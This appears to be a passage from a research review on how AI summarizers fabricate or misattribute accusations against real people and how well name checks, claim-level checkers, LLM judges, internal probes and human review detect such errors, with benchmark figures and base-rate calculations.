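The swapped role and the invented charge get perfect scores under both rules because Reyes and Orme are both in the article. Only "Mark Orme" fails, and only under the stricter rule. The looser rule accepts the name because "Orme" occurs in the article. Nan and colleagues designed the looser rule to allow shortened names, but it also accepts a wrong first name.

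The stricter rule would reject "Jean-Claude Juncker" in a summary of an article that mentions only "Mr Juncker", although the first name is right. Such false alarms seem acceptable when checking accusations, because somebody only has to reread a sentence, whereas a missed error can leave a stranger falsely accused of a crime.

A check that included dates would also flag "2015", which isn't in the article, but it would not detect the conviction. "Orme, a convicted fraudster, runs the fund" contains no date, so it would still pass.

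The check also cannot tell apart two people with the same name. *Measuring text summarization factuality using atomic facts entailment metrics* (2024) describes a separate step, entity disambiguation, in which a program uses the surrounding text to work out which person a name refers to. Without that step, the check only compares strings of letters. If a model attributed another Paul Orme's conviction to the fund manager, the name would still match and the check would miss the error.

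### Two footballers and an alleged punch

*Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* (Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of the wrong-person error involving real people. It quotes an article in which Anderson, the captain of the Scottish football club St Johnstone, claimed that an opponent called Kiernan had punched him. BART, the older summarizer used in several of the experiments on causes, called them "Gary Anderson" and "John Kiernan". Their real names are Steven Anderson and Rob Kiernan.

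The punch comes from an accusation reported in the article, but BART gave the accused man someone else's name. The looser matching rule would accept both names because the surnames are in the article, while the stricter rule would reject both.

Zhang and colleagues then looked at where "Gary" might have come from. They tested a version of BART not yet trained to summarize by having it fill in a blank before "Anderson". With only the first sentence as input, its top five guesses were Paul, Mark, Tom, James and Ryan. With the whole article, they were Craig, Gary, Kier, Steven and Anderson, so the correct name, Steven, came fourth. The researchers think Steven Anderson appeared less often in BART's training text than better-known athletes.

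One remedy is to replace any name that fails the check with a name of the same type from the source, but the summary may then misuse the source's own material. Zhang and colleagues compared this method, which other researchers had proposed, with ordinary BART by having four experts judge summaries of 50 articles. With replacement, the share of entirely faithful summaries was higher (27 percent, up from 15) and the share with material from outside the article was lower (48 percent, down from 54), but the share that misused the article's own material rose from 39 to 57 percent.

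The sample is small, but the result makes sense. If a summary says that police charged an invented man, a program could replace his name with that of the only man in the article, who might be a witness. The summary would then pass the name check and falsely accuse a real person who was involved in the events.

Training can also raise the score without solving this problem. Nan and colleagues removed training examples whose summaries contained names missing from the articles, and BART's score on XSum, the collection of BBC articles, rose from 93.6 to 98.2 percent. BART invented fewer names, but the higher score doesn't show that it attached the remaining names to the right acts.

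Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues gave BART only 54.1 percent on XSum. Nan and colleagues used a looser matching rule and had removed test examples whose human-written summaries contained names missing from the articles. A reported name precision of 95 percent therefore means little unless the developer also describes the matching rule and the test articles.

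### Separating true additions from false ones

Cao and colleagues, who found that about half of BART's additions were true, wanted a program that could tell the true ones from the false. Their method compares two probabilities for each name:

prior = P(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(name | rest of the summary, source)

The prior is the probability a language model gives the name when it sees only the rest of the summary. The posterior is the probability a model gives it when it can also read the article. Cao and colleagues expected both to be low for a false name, because the article would add little support for it. A true addition should have a higher posterior. For example, "Jean-Claude" becomes a likely first name once the model has read about a Mr Juncker addressing the European Parliament.

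For each new name, the program finds the 20 hand-labeled names with the most similar probabilities and uses their labels to classify it. It also factors in whether the name occurs in the article. The labels cover 800 summaries, and Cao and colleagues kept 30 percent of the sample for testing.

The probabilities hardly helped the program judge whether the article supports a name. It was right 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for simply looking for the name in the article. The probabilities did help it judge whether a name was true, raising accuracy from 81.3 to 91.0 percent. But when the program had to sort names into supported, added and true, or added and false, it found only 56 percent of the false additions.

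The results also exclude cases where BART used something from the article in the wrong place, which is the error that matters most for swapped roles. There were 55 of these cases, about 2 percent of the total. One summary put a power station in Swansea, which was where a man in the story came from. Cao and colleagues set these cases aside because they were studying additions, so their accuracy figures don't cover a summary that turns the auditor into the suspect.

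The footballer example suggests another weakness. When BART read the whole article, "Gary" rose from outside its top five guesses to second place, so the article made a false name more likely. Cao and colleagues associate this pattern with true additions. The two experiments used different setups, so this isn't a test of their method, but I would expect this kind of error when a story resembles one about a more famous person with the same surname.

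An accusation in a summary counts as fabricated if it is missing from the source, whether or not it is true. Even a program that could perfectly separate true additions from false ones would therefore miss the fabricated accusations that are true.

### Errors about who did what to whom

The classification by Pagnoni and colleagues makes it easier to see what a name check misses. Their sample source text reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and that COVID-19 vaccines were still in clinical trials. The types most relevant to accusations are:

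- An entity error gives an action the wrong participant, as in "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." This type includes sentences that swap the person who acts and the person acted on.
- A predicate error gets the action wrong, as when "approved" becomes "rejected".
- A coreference error uses a pronoun that points to the wrong person or to nobody.
- An out-of-article error adds information that the source does not contain.

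An entity check can easily miss an entity error, because the wrong name may also appear in the source. The COVID-19 vaccine and the FDA both appear in their source text, as do Reyes and Orme in theirs. The invented charge against Orme is a predicate error, which also requires no new name. The check misses pronouns because the recognizer doesn't mark them. "Reyes questioned Orme, and police later charged her" accuses Reyes, but "her" gives the program nothing more to look up.

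Pagnoni and colleagues had annotators examine 2,250 summaries by older systems, and 60 percent contained at least one error. The most common types were entity and coreference errors in the longer summaries, and out-of-article and entity errors in the one-sentence XSum summaries. A name check can find some out-of-article errors, so it would have looked more useful on XSum than on the longer summaries.

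They also tested existing automatic scores against the annotators' judgments. ROUGE-L, which measures the words a summary shares with a human-written one, best reflected out-of-article errors but correlated negatively with errors in participants, actions and circumstances. Another method, which extracted statements such as "FDA, approved, vaccine" from both texts and compared them, did better on those errors, but its overall correlation with human judgment was only 0.11, and on XSum it was zero. Nan and colleagues had also considered checking relations between names, but they called errors in these relations "much harder to identify" and left them for later work.

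Researchers now routinely treat misattributions as a distinct type of error. *LongNovel* (2026), a test built from summaries of novels, introduces them deliberately. In an example from its instructions, a man hands another man a glass of water and the second man thanks him. In the altered version, the first man gives the thanks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a language model to grade summaries of financial texts for ten types of error, including "Entity Swap", the attribution of facts to the wrong entity.

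Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give a summary separate scores for names, relations and quantities. The relation score compares subjects, verbs and objects, so it could in principle distinguish Reyes reporting the money missing from Reyes taking it. The name and relation scores correlated at only 0.195 on summaries of news, medical, legal and financial texts. In a separate test with 16 older summarizers, the relation score's correlation with human ratings of consistency with the source was 0.51, and the name score's was 0.15.

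That gap is consistent with everything above, but with only 16 systems it could be partly chance. The name score also depends on a human-written summary, so it isn't simply the share of names found. Its correlation with human ratings of individual summaries was just 0.06, but that test was weak because more than four-fifths of the summaries had the top rating.

Katwe and colleagues classified 38 percent of the errors in news summaries as involving entities, 43 percent relations and 19 percent quantities. In legal news, 49 percent involved relations. The researchers had deliberately corrupted some of these summaries, so the shares are only a rough guide to the errors a model makes on its own.

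A relation score may still miss cases where a summary states an accusation with more certainty than the source does. Katwe and colleagues count two statements as matching if a program rates their meanings as similar enough, which lets it accept paraphrases. But "police investigated Orme" and "police charged Orme" might also match, because they have the same subject and object and related verbs. The researchers don't report how their program handles such pairs, so anyone using it on crime news should test that first.

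### Detecting invented names while the model writes

The checks so far examine a finished summary. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to catch invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. The researchers trained probes, small programs that use the numbers inside a model at each token to estimate whether the token belongs to something invented. For training examples, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names in thousands of long answers and label each name as supported or not.

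The measure was the chance that a randomly picked invented name gets a higher score than a randomly picked real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The best probe for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.90, and an older method, which compares several answers to the same question, reached 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of real names, the probe caught 72 percent of invented ones.

At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 names are invented, the probe would catch 72 of them but also flag 90 real ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. That proportion would be higher if inventions were rarer. Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production use. The training labels were also imperfect. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling process found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged names.

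Two further limits, both acknowledged in the paper, matter more for summaries. First, the method doesn't reliably detect false relations between real people or things, so it could miss a false claim like "Orme was charged with theft", which contains no invented name. Second, it doesn't target contradictions of a supplied document, because its labels depend on what a web search can confirm. If a summary mentioned a fraud conviction that Orme really had but the article left out, the labeling process would mark the claim as supported.

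*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Goodfire, is the closest successor. It uses one probe to find factual claims and another to estimate which are invented. The model then keeps, retracts or corrects each suspect claim, and it learns from further probes that score its retractions and corrections. With the full system, Google's Gemma 3 12B made 58 percent fewer unsupported claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model inventing less. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into its answers as it wrote, which seemed to make later claims more accurate. The model was answering from memory, so the figure can't be applied to summaries.

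*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) describes another monitor that runs while the model writes. It caught 68.4 percent of the tokens in false names, and 71.8 percent of its flags were correct. In the paper's example, the warning score jumps near the last word of "The capital of France is Zurich". Zurich is a real city, so a monitor can sometimes detect a real name in the wrong place. But the fact that Paris is the capital appeared many times in the model's training data, while the model has no such information about whether police charged a local fund manager last week.

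*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) describes a program that checks each word of a summary or answer written from a source. The program uses features such as whether the word occurs in the source and how predictable it is. It also uses the neighboring words, because words the source doesn't support tend to come in runs. After an unsupported word, the next word was also unsupported about 90 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent after a supported word.

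The program reached 0.84 on the same measure that Obeso and colleagues used, compared with 0.73 for a version that judged each word separately. The tasks differ too much to rank Itkin's method against Obeso's. Itkin's program does not need access to the inside of the model, so it can be used with commercial chatbots, but it needs finished text because it reads the words on both sides of each word it checks. It also made many mistakes at its standard setting. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsupported words it found with the share of its warnings that were right, was about 0.24 out of a possible 1.

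Neither Itkin nor the teams who built the live monitors measured accusations separately. The article about Orme shows why good results on other words might not apply to accusations. It says police have charged nobody, so even the word "charged" appears in the source.

### Name checks and the documented cases

Of the real cases, the clearest one where a name check would have helped is Frederick Riehl's, in which he asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary accused Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the real complaint. A program comparing the two documents should have found no match for his name and could have stopped the accusation before Riehl read it.

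Most of the other cases would probably have passed a name check. Martin Bernklau's name was on the articles about the crimes that Copilot attributed to him. Benjamin Netanyahu's name was in the notification that Apple's software shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". The case of the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is harder to judge. If Google's model had received only pages about the other man, who shares his surname, a check for the full name would have rejected "Ashley MacIsaac", while a check for the surname alone would have accepted it. But a search for the fiddler presumably also returned pages about him, in which case both checks would have accepted his name.

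If the accused person's full name isn't in the source, the summary may accuse the wrong person, and someone should review it before it goes out. Nicknames, spelling variants and correct names added from outside the source will cause some false alarms, but few summaries accuse anyone, so a person could review every accusation that fails the check.

A name passes the check if the source mentions somebody by that name, whether or not that person did what the summary says. The check is weakest for the people most likely to be given someone else's role, because reporters, witnesses, auditors and victims all appear by name in stories about other people's crimes. To protect them, a program has to compare the whole claim with the source.

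## Checking whole claims against the source document

Early programs for checking a whole claim against its source used methods from two older tasks, comparing pairs of sentences and answering questions. Most current programs are language models, either small models trained only to check claims or the large models behind chatbots.

### Comparing sentence with sentence

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Researchers had trained programs for this task mostly on pairs of sentences, so the programs were poorly suited to whole articles. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) explains that SummaC, a method from 2022, avoids this problem by working at the level of sentences.

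Suppose a summary of the article about the missing £40,000 has four sentences. Three are faithful, and the fourth is "Orme was charged with theft". In its simplest form, the method pairs that sentence with each sentence of the article and estimates the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. The probabilities below are invented but similar to what a good program would produce.

| Sentence in the article | Entails the charge | Contradicts the charge |
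|---|---|---|
| "Dana Reyes told the council that £40,000 is missing from a fund." | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "Paul Orme runs the fund." | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| "Police are investigating." | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| "Police have charged nobody." | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The program scores the sentence by its highest entailment probability, 0.05, so the accusation clearly fails. It would fail even without the last row, because nothing in the article entails a charge. The invented fraud conviction from 2015 would fail for the same reason, even though nothing in the article contradicts it.

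The program then averages the scores of all the sentences in the summary. If the three faithful sentences score 0.95 each, the summary gets 0.725. A developer who rejects summaries below 0.5 would accept this one, because the three accurate sentences offset the false accusation's low score. For detecting false accusations, the lowest sentence score is more useful than the average.

Comparing single sentences also causes false alarms. "Police are investigating the loss of money from a fund run by Paul Orme" is faithful, but a reader needs three sentences of the article to confirm it. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) found a similar problem in a newer checker when they made it read long documents in pieces of about 500 words. In 8 of 11 collections, the checker changed its verdict from supported to unsupported for more than 10 percent of the claims whose wording drew on more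 than one piece.

### Questions and single claims

Other early methods, including QAFactEval, turn the summary into questions. A program might take "Orme was charged with theft" and generate "Who was charged with theft?", to which the summary's answer is "Orme". It then looks for the answer in the article, finds "nobody", and flags the sentence because the answers don't match. This works only if the program can recognize when the article doesn't answer a question. For example, "When was Orme convicted of fraud?" presupposes a conviction, and Belem and colleagues found that language models often write something anyway when the source doesn't cover what they are asked about.

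A single sentence can also mix true and false material. FActScore, from 2023, therefore splits a text into short claims and checks each one. "Orme, convicted of fraud in 2015, runs the fund" becomes "Orme was convicted of fraud", "the conviction was in 2015" and "Orme runs the fund", and only the last has support. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the usual score for such a method:

faithfulness = number of supported claims / number of claims

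This score has the same weakness as SummaC's average. A summary with nineteen supported claims and one invented criminal charge scores 95 percent. The list of failed claims is more useful to Orme than the score. The judge model in *HalluScan* uses general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so it could accept a real conviction that the article never mentions.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can make the program raise a false alarm when a summary faithfully reports an allegation. For example, a careless split turns "Reyes said that Orme took the money" into "Orme took the money".

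Splitting claims before checking them helps more when the text is longer. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 split claims, most of them already single sentences, before ten checkers read them. The average scores barely changed. GPT-4o rose from 76.1 to 76.6, and GPT-5.2 fell from 86.1 to 85.9. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report better results for summaries of several sentences in *GauntletScore*, which describes a commercial system that reads them one sentence at a time. On one set of news summaries, the system corrected 15 verdicts by a model that read each summary whole, 8 of them by isolating a single wrong detail. An invented charge in an otherwise accurate summary is also a single wrong detail.

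Checking every claim with a large model is expensive. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, put the cost of verifying an answer with GPT-4 at more than ten times the cost of writing the answer. In 2024, MiniCheck's developers tried to avoid this expense by using GPT-4 to create examples of supported and unsupported claims, then training much smaller models on them. According to Hobbs and Hinson, a small model trained this way could match GPT-4 at checking claims.

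### Language models as judges

A developer can also give a large language model the article and the summary and ask whether the article supports the summary. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The model needs no special training and can read a whole article at once, so it can combine the sentence about Orme with the one about the police.

FACTS Grounding, the strict benchmark described earlier, relies on such judges. It has 860 public examples and 859 private ones, according to Google DeepMind (2024), which withholds the private ones so that developers can't train on them. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the judges first decide whether the response properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports it. Without the first step, a model could score well by writing almost nothing.

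The original version of FACTS Grounding combined the verdicts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in case any of them rated its own writing too highly. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in three later judges. They saw little sign of it in one case, where two judges ranked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as the most faithful model but the third, Gemini itself, ranked another model first.

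A judge's verdict is still only a model's opinion. To find out how often judges are right, researchers compare them with people.

### FaithBench

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built the *FaithBench* test from the summaries that were hardest for automatic detectors to assess. They started with a collection of passages kept by Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported claims. The passages come from existing datasets for summarization, fact-checking and natural language inference. Some are designed to cause errors, including a type that combines information about two unrelated people in the same profession to see whether a model will confuse them.

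The researchers took summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and ran five popular detectors on them. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed garbled passages and others that needed specialist knowledge of European sports, which left 66 passages and 660 summaries. A later version has 75 passages.

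Eleven people labeled the summaries. About half were graduate students and half machine-learning engineers, and most were experts in detecting hallucinations. Two or three of them read each summary, marked every doubtful phrase and gave it one of three labels:

- *Unwanted*: the passage contradicts the phrase, or the phrase is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- *Benign*: the passage does not support the phrase, but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, "such that a reader finds it acceptable or welcomed".
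- *Questionable*: people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all.

The annotators worked alone at first, then discussed their differences. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for telling unwanted phrases from consistent summaries, but only 0.58 when questionable phrases were a separate category.

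The detectors did little better than coin flips. Bao and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of supported texts accepted + share of unsupported texts caught) / 2

A program that accepts everything or guesses scores 50 percent. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the twelve detectors, scored 57.7 percent. GPT-4o scored 56.3, the best MiniCheck model 55.0, and GPT-3.5 Turbo 44.9.

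FaithBench chose summaries that five detectors disagreed about. At least one detector must be wrong about each such summary, which guarantees low scores, so these figures don't show how detectors do on ordinary summaries. Tamber and colleagues later tested GPT-4o on FaithBench and three other collections, using the same prompt. It scored 62.5 percent on FaithBench and between 80 and 85 percent on the others. FaithBench is evidence that detectors fail on a hard minority of cases, but it provides little evidence of how large that minority is.

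The labels are also a poor fit for accusations. If Orme really had a fraud conviction and a summary added it when the source didn't mention it, the annotators could have labeled the addition benign, because world knowledge supports it. Bao and colleagues counted benign additions as acceptable when they scored the detectors, so a detector that rightly flagged the conviction would have lost points.

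*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the labels "benign" and "questionable" as too vague to apply consistently. The team relabeled many of the FaithBench summaries, added summaries by newer models, and replaced "benign" with "out-dependent", which marks a sentence that the document supports only when combined with outside knowledge. Annotators had to cite a web page for that knowledge. The new label doesn't imply that the addition is welcome, so a developer could allow a summary to add Mr Juncker's first name and still reject one that adds a criminal conviction.

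### How FaithJudge improved on the other detectors

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge worked examples. Each FaithBench article has ten summaries, all labeled by people. To assess one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge the article and the other nine summaries with their labels, including which phrases are wrong and why.

The best existing method had reached 68.8 percent balanced accuracy on FaithBench, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. With FaithJudge's examples, o3-mini reached 84.0 percent and GPT-4o reached 79.5 percent. Having several models vote did not beat o3-mini alone. Because o3-mini was the judge in both tests, its gain must come mostly from the examples, which show the judge what mistakes summaries of that particular article tend to contain.

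Tamber and colleagues left benign and questionable summaries out of these scores, which made the test cleaner than real use. The judge correctly flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 consistent ones. It also flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries.

FaithJudge works only for articles whose summaries people have already labeled. That is fine for a benchmark, which can reuse the same articles for every new model. But FaithJudge can't check a summary of this morning's story about Orme, because nobody has labeled nine summaries of that story.

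### The best detectors of 2026

LLM-AggreFact, the most widely used test for such checkers, combines eleven datasets and contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label. In November 2026 the best published system, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45 percent balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson reported 79.51 percent for GauntletScore, which combines the readings of up to three models, but the difference is far too small to be meaningful.

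Two systems with similar averages can make very different mistakes. The table compares GauntletScore with one of its component models used alone. AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full news articles with summaries of about three sentences, is the part of the test closest to everyday summarization.

| System and test | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
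| GauntletScore, average of all eleven | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Component model, average of all eleven | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| GauntletScore, AggreFact-CNN | 95.0% | 57.9% | 76.5% |
| Component model, AggreFact-CNN | 97.4% | 36.8% | 67.1% |

On the news summaries, GauntletScore had the best result on the leaderboard, but it caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries (58%). With a sample this small, the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

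Large general models show a similar tradeoff between approving unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only a verdict and a probability, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 73.8 percent for Astra and 73.3 percent for Jev, but Astra approved 14.1 percent of the unsupported claims and Jev approved 23.2 percent. The rate of wrongly approved claims matters more than balanced accuracy to someone named in a summary, because any of those claims could be a false accusation against them.

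Some apparent errors are mistakes in the human-written labels. Si and colleagues cite a finding that 9.1 percent of the examples in LLM-AggreFact and a related test were ambiguous and 6.6 percent were mislabeled. On a cleaned version, their own FaithLens scored 86.4 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.1, though on a different measure. Atasoy and colleagues had two people re-examine summaries on which two models and the original labels did not all agree. When the models agreed with each other but not with the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 percent of the time on one dataset and 87 percent on the other. The reviewers had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

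Better labels won't stop checkers from missing unsupported claims that reuse the source's wording. Godbole and Jia tested five checkers from 2024 on summaries and long answers, and the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely followed the source's wording. This matters especially for accusations, because swapping people's roles often produces such claims. Newer checkers may do better, but GauntletScore's component model missed some cases where the news summaries had swapped two sides.

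### Whether any test set covers accusations

None of these results shows how well a detector does on claims that a real person committed a crime. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 test sets on seven properties, such as whether the errors arose naturally and whether people checked the labels. None of the seven covers the harm an error could do or claims about people's conduct. Many of the test sets use news articles, so a few surely contain accusations, but no published test set appears to label them.

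Testing whether a detector catches 90 percent of fabricated accusations, give or take five percentage points, would require about 140 of them. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported summaries of any kind. If one in twenty contained a fabricated accusation, as assumed in an earlier example, there would be about three in AggreFact-CNN and about 20 among the 396 unwanted summaries in FaithBench. Vectara also removed articles with objectionable or explicit content from the collection behind FaithBench, because models may refuse to summarize them, and this may have excluded some reports of violent or sexual crime.

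LLM-AggreFact contains 6,488 unsupported claims in total. If one in twenty were an accusation, there would be more than 300, enough to test a detector. Someone would have to read the claims and mark those that accuse an identifiable person, which would take a few weeks at most. They would also need to mark the supported accusations, because a detector that flags every mention of a crime would catch all the unsupported accusations but be useless, since it would flag the supported ones too.

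Inserting false accusations into accurate summaries would be quicker than collecting natural ones, but the results would be misleading. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on a collection of errors that a model had written on request, and it scored 99.6 percent on the F1 measure. Detectors trained in the same way scored between 66 and 69 percent on two collections of natural errors. Planted accusations may be as easy to detect as the errors written on request, while natural ones blend in with the surrounding sentences.

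### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the error is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 summaries contain a fabricated accusation, and a detector flags 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 90 summaries correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so only 1.8 percent of its 5,085 alarms would be right.

In general, if *p* is the share of summaries with a fabricated accusation, *c* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of other summaries that it wrongly flags, then

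share of alarms that are right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching more fabricated accusations barely helps. If the detector caught all 100, the share of its alarms that are right would rise to 2 percent. For half of its alarms to be right, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one summary in a thousand. If fabricated accusations were ten times as common, about 15 percent of the alarms would be right.

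The assumed detection rate is high by the standards of 2026. On AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore also wrongly flagged 5 percent, but it caught only 58 percent. At those rates, 1.1 percent of the alarms would point to fabricated accusations. Many of the others would point to real but less serious errors, such as a wrong weekday, and a reviewer looking for accusations would have to sort through them all.

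#### Adding a second stage

A second check of the flagged summaries can remove many false alarms, but it removes fewer if the two checks make the same mistakes. The table starts from the same 100,000 summaries. Its last row assumes that 5,000 of them accuse somebody, truly or falsely, and that a program can pick these out without error.

| Procedure | Fabricated accusations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
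|---|---|---|---|
| One check of every summary | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Second check with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Second check that repeats half of the false alarms | 81 | 2,498 | 3.1% |
| One check, only of summaries that accuse somebody | 90 | 245 | 27% |

The second row is too optimistic because different language models often make mistakes on the same summaries. Requiring more checks to agree before a claim is flagged also lets more accusations through. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. It accepted 2.7 percentage points more of the supported claims than its strictest component did alone, but caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones.

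Picking out the accusations first works as well as the ideal second check and loses none of the 90. This resembles the recheck of allegations that Volokh proposed. Real software would miss some accusations, and the detector may wrongly flag more than 5 percent of these summaries, because it is hard to distinguish "investigated" from "charged".

Developers more often use a second stage to save money, which can let more unsupported claims through. Do Rosario and Atef let Jev decide the claims it was confident about and sent the rest to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost from $8.93 to $2.92 per thousand claims with no measurable loss of balanced accuracy. But the combination approved 19.2 percent of unsupported claims, versus 14.1 percent for Astra alone, because claims that Jev confidently approved never went to Astra. Choosing the same number of claims for Astra at random worked about as well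 as using Jev's confidence. Sending every accusation to the stronger model, regardless of the cheaper model's confidence, should avoid this problem, but they did not test this.

#### Human review

Ding and colleagues suggest having programs clear the easy sentences and people check the difficult minority. The easy ones seem safe to clear. When GauntletScore's two cheaper models both confidently rated a claim as supported, they were right 98.7 percent of the time, though their agreement settled only a fifth of the claims.

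At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 170 hours to go through the 5,085 alarms from a single check, and would find 90 accusations. Checking only summaries that accuse somebody produces 335 alarms, which would take about 11 hours to review. The longer list is also harder to review well. Hobbs and Hinson warn that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false flags. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty alarms in a row may also dismiss the one about Orme.

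Reviewers also disagree with each other. In the study by Atasoy and colleagues, the two reviewers worked separately and gave the same verdict on 88 percent of the disputed summaries in one dataset and 83 percent in the other. An invented conviction should be easier to agree on than most errors, because the article either reports one or doesn't. Cases where the summary states a claim with more certainty than the article does will be harder. Reviewers see only what the detector flagged, so the 10 accusations it missed still reach readers.

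#### Counting with an imperfect detector

A researcher who only wants to know how common fabricated accusations are might skip the review and correct the detector's count instead. If the detector flags a share *r* of all summaries, the estimate is

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, the detector flags 5.085 percent, and the formula corrects this to exactly 0.1 percent, or 100 in 100,000. Godbole and Jia found that, with some caveats, corrections of this kind can reduce the error in estimates of how often a model makes unsupported claims.

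When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector flags 5.1 percent of the harmless summaries but the researcher believes the figure is 5 percent. The formula then gives about 218 accusations instead of 100. Nobody knows a detector's false-alarm rate that precisely, and the rate changes from one kind of text to another. On a set of summarized interviews, Godbole and Jia found that one checker underestimated the share of unsupported claims by about 12 percentage points and another overestimated it by about 11, although the two had the same balanced accuracy. Estimating how often summaries falsely accuse people therefore requires human readers to confirm each accusation.

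## How often summaries contain unsupported accusations

Nobody appears to have published a count of fabricated accusations in AI summaries. A rough estimate requires the average number of unsupported claims per summary and the share of those claims that accuse an identifiable person. If there were one unsupported claim in every ten summaries, and one in twenty of those claims were an accusation, one summary in 200 would contain a fabricated accusation. Researchers have measured the first figure many times, with very different results, but have hardly studied the second, so the one in twenty is a guess.

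### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, the company whose passages went into FaithBench, publishes a widely used ranking of language models. It gives each model a set of articles and tells it to summarize each one using only that article, without inferring anything, in no more than a fifth of the original length. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination and publishes the share of summaries below that threshold. Refusals don't count against a model, but Vectara separately reports how many articles each model summarized.

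The original ranking used 1,000 articles, and the best models' rates had become similar. GPT-4o's was 1.5 percent. In November 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, and the rates rose sharply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3 percent. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

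The rates rose because the test became harder. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, and about half are complex texts, such as a technical manual on how an electronic device starts up. Vectara found higher rates for complex articles than for simple ones, and generally higher rates for longer articles. It also reworded the instructions to the models, so the new articles may not be the only cause of the increase.

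Length raises the rate partly through simple arithmetic. If each claim in a summary has a probability *q* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, then the probability that a summary of *k* claims has at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each claim has a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong (*q* = 0.005), a summary of 5 claims has a 2.5 percent chance of containing an error, and a summary of 40 claims has an 18 percent chance. A model with the same error rate on every claim would therefore be flagged about seven times as often on the longer summaries, provided the detector can find one bad claim among forty.

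Vectara's rates are also only the share of summaries that a program flagged. Tamber and colleagues, who work on the leaderboard, acknowledge that current detectors have limitations. When a model's rate is as low as 3 percent, many of the flagged summaries could be false alarms.

### Why reasoning models did worse

Vectara notes that several models with rates above 10 percent were reasoning models, but it doesn't explain why. Its earlier *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, which used the older articles, reports a rate of 14.3 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 3.9 percent for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o1 also did worse than GPT-4o, but the gap was smaller, at 2.4 percent versus 1.5 percent.

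To find out whether the reasoning was at fault, Vectara gave R1's intermediate steps to V3 and told it to use them when writing its own summary. If R1 had introduced the errors while reasoning, V3 should have copied some of them. Instead, V3's error rate fell slightly, to 3.3 percent. When Vectara asked V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5 percent. Vectara concluded that reasoning was probably not the main cause. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because V3 may have ignored any errors in R1's reasoning.

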